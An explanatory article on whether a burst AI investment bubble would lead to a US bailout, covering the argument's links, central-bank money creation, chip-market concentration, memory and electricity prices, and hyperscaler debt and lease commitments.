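# Would governments and central banks bail out AI companies, and who would pay?

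## What the bailout argument claims

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, technology companies have been building data centres, buying chips and securing electricity for artificial intelligence (AI) at a pace with few precedents. Many investors and economists suspect that this build-out is a bubble, meaning that asset prices or investment exceed what later income can justify. Some also predict that when the bubble bursts, the US government will bail out the industry, using public money or guarantees to spare firms, their owners or their lenders from losses. The public would then pay through taxes, government debt or inflation.

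Most of the spending comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) uses the companies' own guidance to put combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The companies that sell AI models earn far less. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reportedly ended November with revenue running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months before (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). Its rival Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, a pace of $68 billion a year (ABC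 News, 2026, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*). Together the two earn about a sixth of what the four hyperscalers spend. *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (2026), by the economist Dean Baker, puts all AI investment near $1 trillion a year, or roughly 3% of US gross domestic product (GDP).

Private capital was still available in November 2026, when Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Forlini reported that OpenAI, by contrast, was still struggling to complete a $20 billion round after cutting both its target valuation and the sum it was seeking.

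### The argument in its strongest form

The most complete popular version of the argument is *Situationship*, by Arthur Hayes, a Bitcoin investor who writes as cryptohayes. Hayes argues that a data centre is a property development with chips inside, but that lenders treat it as a technology company. The hyperscalers paid for the early build-out from their own cash flow and now increasingly have to borrow or sell shares. Newer chips will do far more work in the same building, so demand for AI can keep growing while some data centres fail to cover their debts. Hayes expects construction growth to slow from the middle or end of 2027. He expects the weakest borrowers to get into trouble then, along with the lenders who borrowed most to finance them.

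Hayes argues that Washington then steps in. It has treated leadership over China in AI as a matter of "national security", so it creates more money than it did after 2008 to save the companies and their financiers. Bank loan officers expect this rescue, so they lend even though the loans may go bad. Citizens bear the risk of this backstop, a promise to cover losses, which may cost nothing until losses occur. The politics also favour a rescue, because each user of the currency loses too little to organise against it, while the companies and their lenders stand to lose a great deal and have strong reason to lobby for it.

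Hayes has a stake in the forecast. The essay predicts that the new money will carry Bitcoin to $1 million, and it acknowledges that crypto investors' wealth rises and falls with money printing. Simon Dixon, a Bitcoin advocate quoted in BeInCrypto's *Arthur Hayes Warns AI is Fueling History's Biggest Liquidity Bubble*, expects government borrowing to fund the bailout and a crisis to justify bond purchases by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The expectation extends beyond crypto. On the right, Horowitz (2026) warns in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that "too big to fail" is coming back for an industry that runs on debt. A libertarian essay on Mises Wire treats national security as the new excuse for state-backed computing. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, written for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to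 prepare now to refuse the industry's demands. This wide agreement is weak evidence that a bailout will happen, because several of these writers are warning of one in order to prevent it.

The term "bailout" is also used loosely. *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA* (Raskin and Karlsson, 2026) applies it to a bill that would loosen environmental review for data centres and other projects. Faster permits may be worth a lot to a developer, but they don't cover anyone's losses.

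Stripped of its predictions about dates and Bitcoin, the argument is a chain of four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | AI investment earns much less than it cost | Market data on chips and their buyers; company filings |
| Spread | The losses reach something the state will not let fail | Filings that show who lent and who gave guarantees; central banks' surveys and scenarios |
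| Rescue | The state responds with public money or guarantees | Economic models; past busts; statements by companies and officials; law |
| Cost | The public pays through taxes, debt or inflation | The terms and results of past rescues; household data on inflation |

All four steps have to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so the conclusion can be unlikely even if every step is likely. The steps also affect one another. Lenders who expect a rescue lend more freely, which makes large losses more likely. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss.

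### Overvalued shares and wasted investment

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. When those expectations fall, the people who chose to own the shares lose money, but the company's data centres and servers keep running. For example, Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $500 billion of market value in a single day in October 2026 after disappointing results.

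Wasted investment is a different kind of loss. Labour, steel and chips have gone into something that will never earn back its cost, and a recovery in the share price would not bring them back. If the owner borrowed to build it, the lender may lose money too.

The evidence on overvaluation is mixed. In October 2025, Bank of England staff found that one long-run measure of US share prices relative to earnings was close to its peak in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. AI shares traded at 31 times expected earnings, compared with 19 times for the wider S&P 500. But the Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) also cites work by Bank of Italy staff, who judged such prices justifiable if profits grow as forecast.

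The usual test of whether the investment is wasteful compares it with the revenue needed to justify it. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites J.P. Morgan analysts who expected $5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending over five years and estimated that it would need $650 billion a year in revenue. Consultants at Bain put the revenue needed at $2 trillion. When Ramzanali wrote in March, the full-year figures available were 2025 revenues of $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic. Their combined revenue is now running at about $118 billion a year, which narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it. That figure excludes what the hyperscalers earn by putting AI into their own products.

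A crash can ruin investors even if AI succeeds as a technology. Bank of England staff recount that many AI-related shares fell in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that cast doubt on how much computing power AI needs. Baker notes that China's index of AI and technology shares has since dropped 40%, while Chinese models were taking a growing share of the world market.

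### Who would need rescuing

How far losses spread depends on who holds the assets and how much they borrowed to buy them. Until 2025 the boom was mainly in share prices, so the Bank of England staff thought a fall would not necessarily do severe damage to the financial system. They expected the danger to grow with debt. They cited a Morgan Stanley projection of $2.9 trillion in AI infrastructure spending from 2025 to 2028, with $1.5 trillion of it from outside the companies' own cash flow. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets, would supply $800 billion. Ramzanali points out that much of this "private" money belongs to ordinary people, since the funds invest for pension plans, life insurers and retirement accounts.

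The remedy for a borrower in trouble depends on whether it is short of cash or will never be able to repay in full. Suppose a data-centre company owes $10 billion this month and has almost no cash. If its contracts are worth $15 billion today, it has a liquidity problem. A loan covers the debt until the contract income arrives, and the lender gets its money back. If the contracts are worth only $6 billion, the company is insolvent. A loan then delays the $4 billion loss but doesn't prevent it, and a public lender may end up bearing that loss instead of a private one.

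The two are hard to tell apart in a panic, because the value of the contracts depends on whether the customers survive. AI chips also lose value quickly as better ones arrive, so Hayes doubts that a lender who seizes a data centre full of obsolete hardware will recover much.

Who is rescued matters as much as the borrower's condition. A government can save an AI company, which also protects its shareholders. It can let the company go bankrupt but protect its lenders. Or it can let both take their losses and support the economy as a whole, for instance when the central bank cuts interest rates. A rate cut helps AI companies along with home buyers and car makers, but it doesn't forgive any particular firm's debts.

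Baker argues that AI companies that cannot pay their debts should go through bankruptcy, which wipes out shareholders and keeps useful businesses running. The same should apply to insurers that lent to them, though the federal government should be ready to ensure that most annuities, the retirement incomes those insurers owe, are paid in full. Deposit insurance already protects bank customers when a bank fails. People whose retirement accounts held AI shares would get no compensation. The government would then spend heavily on health, education and clean energy to replace the lost demand.

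A large bust could therefore lead to enormous public spending without any bailout of AI. A bailout becomes more plausible if the losses spread in the way Ramzanali fears. A bust confined to the sector would stop data-centre projects and bankrupt suppliers, but in an economy-wide crash, lenders with heavy losses would also cut credit to unrelated businesses, and funds and insurers might become insolvent. Ramzanali also opposes rescuing AI firms or their financiers, but a government would find it hardest to refuse in an economy-wide crash.

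### What a treasury and a central bank can do

A treasury raises money through taxes or borrowing and spends it as the legislature has authorised. It can give money away, buy shares and accept losses. A central bank sets short-term interest rates, buys bonds and lends against collateral (assets it keeps if the borrower defaults). Its classic task in an emergency is to lend to sound institutions that are short of cash. The Levy Institute's *Minsky's Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash* follows the economist Hyman Minsky in dividing the roles similarly, with the Federal Reserve acting as lender of last resort and the Treasury paying for public jobs.

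Only the central bank can create the money that banks use to pay one another. A bond purchase shows how:

1. The Federal Reserve agrees to buy a government bond from a pension fund for $100 million.
2. It pays by adding $100 million to the account that the fund's bank holds at the Federal Reserve. Balances of this kind are bank reserves. The Federal Reserve does not draw on savings or tax receipts; it enters a larger number.
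3. The bank adds $100 million to the pension fund's deposit account.

The pension fund is no richer, since it has given up a bond of equal value, but the public now holds $100 million more in money. When central banks buy bonds this way on a large scale, it is called quantitative easing. If the Federal Reserve later sells the bond to another fund, the entries are reversed and the money disappears. Ordinary banks also create money when they make loans, by crediting borrowers with new deposits, and the term "monetary expansion" covers money created either way.

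A bailout and money creation can happen separately, though the popular argument tends to treat them as one event. If the Treasury sells a bond to a pension fund and gives the proceeds to an AI company, that is a bailout, but it creates no new money. If the Federal Reserve buys government bonds during a recession, it creates money but may not rescue anyone in particular. For the state to print money to save AI, both must happen at once. Either the Treasury borrows to cover the losses while the central bank buys the debt, or the central bank lends directly and is not repaid.

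### Loans, guarantees, shares and tax credits

Public support comes in several forms, and a headline figure is a poor measure of the risk. For example, a company might want $10 billion for a data centre that would sell for $4 billion if the project failed.

| Form of support | Public outlay at the start | If the project fails | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan of $10 billion | $10 billion | The public loses $6 billion, plus unpaid interest | It gets the loan back with interest |
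| Guarantee of a $10 billion private loan | Nothing | It pays the lender the missing $6 billion | It keeps any fee it charged |
| Purchase of $10 billion in shares | $10 billion | It can lose everything, since creditors collect first | It shares in the profits |
| Tax credit for 30% of the cost | $3 billion in lost revenue | The $3 billion is gone, with no further loss | The $3 billion is gone all the same |

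The guarantee helps the borrower from the first day, because lenders accept a lower interest rate when the government promises to cover the loan. If the chance of failure is 20% and the guarantee would cost $6 billion in that event, its expected cost is $1.2 billion, even if the government never ends up paying. Much of its political appeal comes from looking free. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) recounts how OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested a guarantee in November 2025 and then walked the suggestion back. Of the four forms of help, buying shares exposes the public to the largest loss, but it also gives the public a claim on the recovery. Ramzanali would insist on public stakes or some comparable benefit in return for any relief.

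### How the cost would reach the public

A rescue can make a profit if the borrowers repay, but it can also lose money. A loss of $500 billion, an arbitrary round figure, would equal about 1.5% of a year's US GDP, or roughly $1,500 per resident. Congress could cover the loss by raising taxes, which means deciding who pays, or by borrowing, which postpones that decision and adds interest. Losses at the Federal Reserve would also affect the budget, because it sends its profits to the Treasury and would have less to send.

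Inflation would spread the cost through the inflation tax, the purchasing power that holders of money and fixed-value claims lose when prices rise. But new money raises prices only when people try to buy more than the economy can supply, and a crash lowers demand. Baker uses the common estimate that households cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A $30 trillion to $40 trillion fall in share values would then reduce consumption by $900 billion to $1.2 trillion a year, on top of the lost investment. Baker argues that this would leave so many workers and factories idle that the government could spend freely without much fear of inflation.

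The timing of a rescue therefore matters. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), while consumer prices rose at a 2.1% rate. If support arrived before spending had dropped, or continued after it had recovered, the economy would have far less idle capacity than Baker assumes, and more of the support would raise prices.

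## Market data: how few firms buy and make the chips, and what other buyers pay

How far losses from AI would spread depends partly on how many firms buy the chips and how many make them. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, chips designed by one company provide about two-thirds of it, and one manufacturer produces nearly all leading-edge AI chips.

### From chip design to data centre

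The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that by the end of 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Google came second, mostly with tensor processing units (TPUs), which it designs for its own data centres. Amazon and AMD had smaller shares, and the Chinese company Huawei sold about 6% of the chips in 2025.

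Nvidia's rivals are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, Google's chip partner, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. Epoch uses the H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip, as its unit of computing power.

But most of these rivals depend on the same manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which produces nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. A customer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's TPUs still relies on TSMC. Huawei has a separate supply chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

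TSMC needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast, expensive memory that sits beside the processor and comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). They also took 80% to 85% of TSMC's capacity for the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. But they used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, the silicon discs that become processors, because phone and PC makers want those too.

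A drop in AI orders would therefore affect the suppliers differently. TSMC could sell more of its wafers to phone companies. HBM has almost no use outside AI, so its makers would have to switch production lines back to ordinary memory. HBM makers have also gained the most from the boom. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase.

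Ownership of AI chips is less concentrated than their production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By its estimate, Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

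### A number for concentration

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, take each firm's percentage share, square it, and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + ...

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while ten equal firms score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one dominant firm scores higher than a market with the same number of equal firms. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

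Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Google owned about 5 million. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures for Amazon (2.5 million), Meta (2.25 million) and Oracle (just over 1 million). These four companies and Microsoft together owned 71% of the total, which leaves roughly 3.4 million for Microsoft.

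| Owner | Share of capacity, % | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 17 | 289 |
| Amazon | 13 | 169 |
| Meta | 11 | 121 |
| Oracle | 5 | 25 |
| **Five hyperscalers** | **71** | **1,229** |

The other 29% adds little to the index. If thousands of small owners held it, their squared shares would add almost nothing, and if each remaining owner were as large as Oracle, they would add about 140. The index for ownership is therefore between roughly 1,230 and 1,370, about the same as for seven or eight firms of equal size.

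The production layers score much higher. Nvidia's 66% share of computing capacity alone contributes 4,356. Three HBM makers with equal shares would score 3,333, and any unequal split would score more. If TSMC made every AI chip except Huawei's 6%, manufacturing would score nearly 8,900.

The low HHI score for ownership can be misleading because the index treats each owner as a separate decision-maker. The hyperscalers watch the same AI revenues and share prices, and may all cut spending in the same month. If all five moved together, they would act like one buyer with 71% of the market, which alone would add 5,041 points to the HHI.

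The index also covers only companies that own chips, not those that rent them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. OpenAI gets its capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. If either company failed, several owners would lose a customer at once. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than half its revenue.

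Most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading model developers. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, or 8% to 9% of the world total. The hyperscalers also use their chips to choose advertisements, improve search and serve other cloud customers.

The HHI does not measure debt. Outside investors may own part of a data centre that Epoch assigns to a technology company, and the building may be collateral for a loan. Epoch advises against using its ownership figures to judge a company's financial assets.

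### Why large buyers can make a crash milder

Suppose $40 billion of data centres turn out to be worthless. If one company owns them all and has $100 billion a year in income from advertising and cloud services, the loss equals about five months of that income. Its shareholders bear the loss, and its lenders still get paid. If instead forty small companies each borrowed $1 billion to build them and have no other income, all forty default and their lenders lose the $40 billion.

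The second step in the bailout argument, that losses would spread through the financial system, can therefore fail when the buyers are a few rich companies. Their shareholders absorb losses from a bad investment before the financial system does. How much they can absorb depends on how much the companies have borrowed or promised to pay.

A growing share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from buyers with smaller financial reserves than the hyperscalers. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of this, and AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to the second group rose 195%. These figures imply that the hyperscalers' share fell from about 69% to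 56% in a year.

The HHI would overstate how healthy that diversification is. Some of the newer buyers are specialist clouds that do little except rent out chips, and they have no search engine or online shop to cover their costs if rents collapse. Some of their capacity also goes to hyperscalers. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from smaller clouds and then rents it to its own customers, so part of the apparent diversification is still hyperscaler demand, met through another company.

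### When one large buyer halves its orders

With so few large buyers, one company's change of plan can also affect every supplier at once. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) draws on Nvidia's filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026. Over the first six months of the financial year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, or 44% together. Nvidia did not name the 16% customer. A direct customer may assemble servers for others, so the 16% may combine orders from several data-centre owners.

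Suppose, though, that it is a single buyer and halves its orders. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, and its operating income (profit before interest and tax) was $63.7 billion.

1. The customer normally buys 16% of $96.2 billion, or $15.4 billion a quarter. Halving that costs Nvidia $7.7 billion, or 8% of its revenue.
2. Production takes about 25 cents of each dollar of Nvidia's sales. If Nvidia can cancel the matching production, it saves $1.9 billion, and its operating income falls by $5.8 billion to about $58 billion. If it has to pay for the components anyway, its operating income falls to $56 billion.
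3. If Nvidia does cancel, its suppliers lose that $1.9 billion. Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so HBM makers could lose up to $1.2 billion. TSMC could lose more than $500 million in processors and packaging. The true amounts would be somewhat lower, because Nvidia also pays for racks and networking equipment.
4. The buyer needs fewer buildings, transformers and cooling systems as well, so companies that never deal with Nvidia lose orders in the same quarter.

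If one buyer cut its orders, Nvidia would remain very profitable. In the current shortage it might not even lose the sales, since other customers would probably take the chips. Makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have effectively sold out, and Epoch expects memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027. Such a cut would do serious damage only if the other buyers no longer wanted the chips either.

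If all the hyperscalers halved their orders from October's level, Nvidia would lose about $30 billion a quarter, or 26% of its revenue. Its operating income would fall from $77.5 billion to about $55 billion if it could cancel the matching production, or to about $47 billion if it could not.

Nvidia may have little freedom to cancel its supply commitments, which have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Producing what it sold in the October quarter cost about $29 billion, so the commitments equal more than three years of production at that rate. Nvidia expects to grow, which would use up the supplies sooner. But in a slump, either Nvidia would pay for parts it could not sell or its suppliers would accept smaller orders. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts its total commitments to suppliers and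 customers at $540 billion, which includes some of the circular financing between Nvidia and the companies that buy its chips.

Much of the suppliers' loss would also fall outside the United States. TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung are among Asia's most valuable companies, and the US government would have less political reason to rescue their shareholders than those of an American firm. Governments can be afraid to let a large firm fail, but the largest firms in this supply chain are among the least likely to run out of money, while specialist cloud companies and their lenders are at greater risk.

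### Phones and memory

The AI boom already costs people who never use AI, because they buy products that need the same inputs. The companies that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also make the memory in phones, cars and games consoles. When AI buyers offer more for memory, manufacturers sell them more of their output, and everyone else competes for the rest. Epoch AI found that AI demand pushed up memory prices in all these industries in 2025.

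The shortage has since reached consumers. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) covers a December forecast by the market researcher IDC. According to IDC, supply agreements and AI orders have tied up about half of the available memory capacity. For 2026 as a whole, it expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% and shipments of phones and PCs to each fall by about 14%. It expects shipments to fall again in 2027.

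Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most, because an extra $20 of memory adds 10% to the cost of a $200 phone but only 2% to that of a $1,000 phone. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Losing cheap models raises the average price even if no remaining model becomes more expensive, so the 29% figure probably overstates the increase for any particular phone. But it understates the problem for someone who could only afford a $150 model.

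Demand from AI may next affect the supply of processors to other buyers. AI chip designers have so far used a small part of the world's leading-edge wafers, but Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced. Epoch expects AI to take a growing share of that capacity. AI companies can get more of it by outbidding phone and PC makers, without waiting for a new factory.

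### Electricity bills near data centres

Data centres can raise other customers' electricity bills in two main ways. They may need new power lines, whose cost the utility spreads over all its customers, or they may compete for a limited supply of power.

The clearest estimate of the second effect comes from PJM, which runs the grid for Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states. One of them, Virginia, has the world's largest cluster of data centres. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners offer to have their plants available when demand peaks. Every winning plant receives the price of the most expensive one needed, so extra demand can raise the payment to all of them. In the auction for the year from June 2025, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day.

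In its *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction* (2025), Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated the auction result without existing and forecast data-centre demand. The total bill would have been $5.4 billion instead of $14.7 billion. Data centres accounted for the other $9.3 billion, or about $140 for each of the roughly 65 million people in the region. Businesses pay part of that, so households pay less than $140 per person on average. The estimate covers all data centres, including those that store email and stream films.

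Prices in the same auction also rose because owners had retired some power plants and because PJM had changed its rules so that gas plants counted for less, since they sometimes fail in extreme cold. Extra demand raises prices far more when supply is already tight, so data centres would not necessarily have caused the monitor's $9.3 billion increase on a grid with plenty of spare plants.

Between 2019 and 2024, US states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases, according to *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), a study led by Ryan Wiser at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The researchers attributed much of the rise in other states to wildfires, natural gas prices, some state policies on solar power, and the cost of replacing and strengthening local grids.

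Both findings can be true, because the effect of data centres on electricity prices depends on whether the grid has spare capacity. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents for each. If data centres add 1 billion kilowatt-hours and the grid has enough spare capacity, the cost falls to about 9.1 cents. If they require another $200 million a year in power plants and lines, it rises to about 10.9 cents. The Berkeley data end in 2024, before PJM's higher auction price took effect, and cover years when many states still had spare capacity. They are good evidence against blaming data centres for every rise in electricity bills since 2019, but weaker evidence about how the much larger projects now under construction will affect bills.

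### Dearer phones are not the same as inflation

Higher prices for memory and power are changes in relative prices, meaning that these goods become more expensive compared with others. They can happen without a bailout or new money, because AI companies outbid other buyers for scarce supplies.

Suppose a household spends $5,000 a month, and its $150 monthly electricity bill rises by 10%, or $15. It also replaces a $500 phone every three years, and a 29% price increase adds $145, or about $4 a month. The household now pays about $19 more a month for the same things, or 0.4% of its budget. If its income has not changed, it has $19 less for restaurants or clothes, and weaker demand there holds those prices down.

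General inflation is a continuing rise in prices across the economy, and the inflation tax it brings falls even on people who never need a new phone. A jump in phone and power prices can raise measured inflation for a time, because restaurants don't immediately cut their prices when customers have $19 less to spend. Central banks then have to judge whether the increase will last.

Higher phone prices are a real cost to the public, but they aren't evidence of a bailout, because they aren't caused by the state printing money for AI. A crash would probably lower memory prices, since manufacturers could shift production back to phones and PCs. Electricity bills might not fall in the same way. If a utility has built lines and power plants for data centres that then close or never open, regulators may let it recover the cost from everyone still connected to the grid.

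## Company filings: who owes money and who has promised to pay

A rich company can absorb a bad investment only if the income needed to cover the loss is not already committed to repaying debt or making other promised payments. In 2026 the hyperscalers began to borrow heavily, and their promised future payments have grown faster than their debt.

### How much AI companies have borrowed

The Federal Reserve examined this borrowing in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. None of the five previous editions had a section on data-centre debt. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The monthly average was about six times that of 2023. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure*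 (2026) links to another estimate of $599 billion, based on a different definition of AI debt.

Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade debt that non-financial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Rating agencies consider investment-grade borrowers unlikely to default. A pension fund that buys a proportional share of every new bond of this kind now puts almost a third of that money into AI, whatever its managers think of the technology.

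The Federal Reserve estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of this debt is outstanding in public markets, where investors can trade it. Private loans add to that amount and make the total hard to measure.

Much of the borrowing is by very strong companies. The Federal Reserve examined seven: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Michael Barr, a member of its board, expects their recorded debt to pass $800 billion before the end of 2026, although EconoTimes reports that it already had by the middle of the year.

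### What the $3 trillion contains

The same seven companies have more than $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, which bind them but which they do not record as debt. More than $1 trillion is rent on leases that have not started. A company records a lease on its balance sheet only once it can use the building. Another $2 trillion or more consists of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer must pay even if it doesn't take the goods.

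Barr called the total a "potential maximum nominal value" in a speech on 16 November, which EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) covers in detail. "Nominal" means payments due decades from now count at face value. A 20-year lease at $1 billion a year adds $20 billion to the total, but a company that earns 6% on its money would need only about $11.5 billion today to cover the payments. "Maximum" means each guarantee counts in full, even though the company pays only if something goes wrong. For these reasons, the Federal Reserve warns against comparing the $3 trillion directly with the $800 billion of debt.

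In *How to Read an AI Headline*, the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) tried to work out what the total contains. It added up the figures in each company's filing nearest to 30 June and reached $3.18 trillion.

| Type of commitment | Amount | Share | Large items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet started | $1.14 trillion | 36% | Microsoft $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% | Alphabet $707 billion, Nvidia $279 billion |
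| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | 4% | Alphabet $51 billion, Broadcom $29 billion, Meta $28 billion |

The newsletter uses an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, to help prepare its work, and the Federal Reserve has not published a breakdown that would confirm the result. Some of the figures match other reports. *Nvidia weighs $250 billion guarantee* (James, 2026) also puts the lease guarantees that Nvidia had disclosed by July at $3.5 billion. The $279 billion of Nvidia supply contracts matches the level of its commitments before they rose to $390 billion.

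The newsletter's total is also somewhat higher than the $3.07 trillion it reads from the Federal Reserve's chart, mainly because it found more leases. Its figure for contracts and guarantees together is $25 billion below the chart's. Even if that whole difference were missing guarantees, they would make up less than 5% of the total.

But the share is rising. In August Nvidia signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio, which would bring the guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7%. Including that guarantee and the later increase in Nvidia's supply contracts, the total would be about $3.4 trillion.

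Most of the $3 trillion therefore pays for things the seven companies plan to use, and if those things turn out to be worth less than they cost, the companies lose only the difference. Some contracts may have little to do with AI, since Alphabet's $707 billion includes payments for content. The total can also include the same chip twice, once in a cloud company's order to Nvidia and again in Nvidia's order for the parts.

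More than 4% of the total matters to outside lenders, because developers and suppliers borrow against the leases and orders. If a developer borrows $5 billion against a 15-year lease with Microsoft, the lender relies on Microsoft's rent much as it would on a guarantee.

### How Meta can rent a campus and guarantee its value

Meta has promised to pay rent for the buildings on its Louisiana campus. It has also given a residual value guarantee, which means it will make up the difference if the buildings are worth less than a set amount when the lease ends.

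Companies often combine these promises with a special purpose entity, a company that exists to own one project and owe the project's debts. With round numbers that are not Meta's, the arrangement works like this:

1. Investors set up the entity with $2 billion. It borrows another $8 billion and builds a $10 billion campus.
2. A technology company signs a lease. Its rent covers the interest and repays $2 billion of the loan by the time the lease ends.
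3. The lenders are still owed $6 billion at that point. They worry that the tenant will leave and that nobody else will want the buildings, so the technology company guarantees that the campus will be worth at least $6 billion.
4. If the campus is then worth $4 billion, the technology company pays the missing $2 billion. If it is worth $7 billion, the company pays nothing.

The entity owes the $8 billion, so the technology company doesn't report the loan as its own debt. It records the rent once the lease starts, but it records the guarantee only if it considers a payment probable. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Meta does not consider a payment on its Louisiana guarantee probable and has recorded no liability for it.

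Meta discloses its maximum exposure in its filing, including both the rent and the guarantee because it could owe both. But the accounting rule makes the balance sheet a poor early warning. A company may report no liability for years and then a large one in the quarter when data-centre values fall, just as its lenders are becoming nervous.

At its Louisiana campus, Meta is both the tenant and the guarantor. The guarantee protects the other parties if Meta no longer wants the campus, but adds little if Meta cannot pay. Those who finance the buildings in effect depend on Meta's advertising business to get their money back. If the campus proves useless but that business stays healthy, Meta's shareholders bear most of the loss.

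Chip makers offer similar protection on hardware. An AI company can borrow to buy processors using them as collateral, with the chip maker promising that they will keep a certain resale value. This reduces the lender's risk from aging chips and helps the chip maker make a sale. But if the borrower defaults during a chip glut, the chip maker has to pay just when its new chips are hardest to sell.

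### When suppliers finance their customers

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, who spends it on the supplier's products. Barr said large cloud companies and makers of graphics chips have invested more than $100 billion in shares of AI model developers and cloud start-ups, which use the money to buy chips or rent computing from those investors.

Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends all of it on the chip maker's products. If the chips cost $2.5 billion to make, the chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of profit. Its cash falls by $2.5 billion, and it holds shares in the developer. Those shares may be worth more than $10 billion if the developer succeeds. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses the $2.5 billion it spent making the chips.

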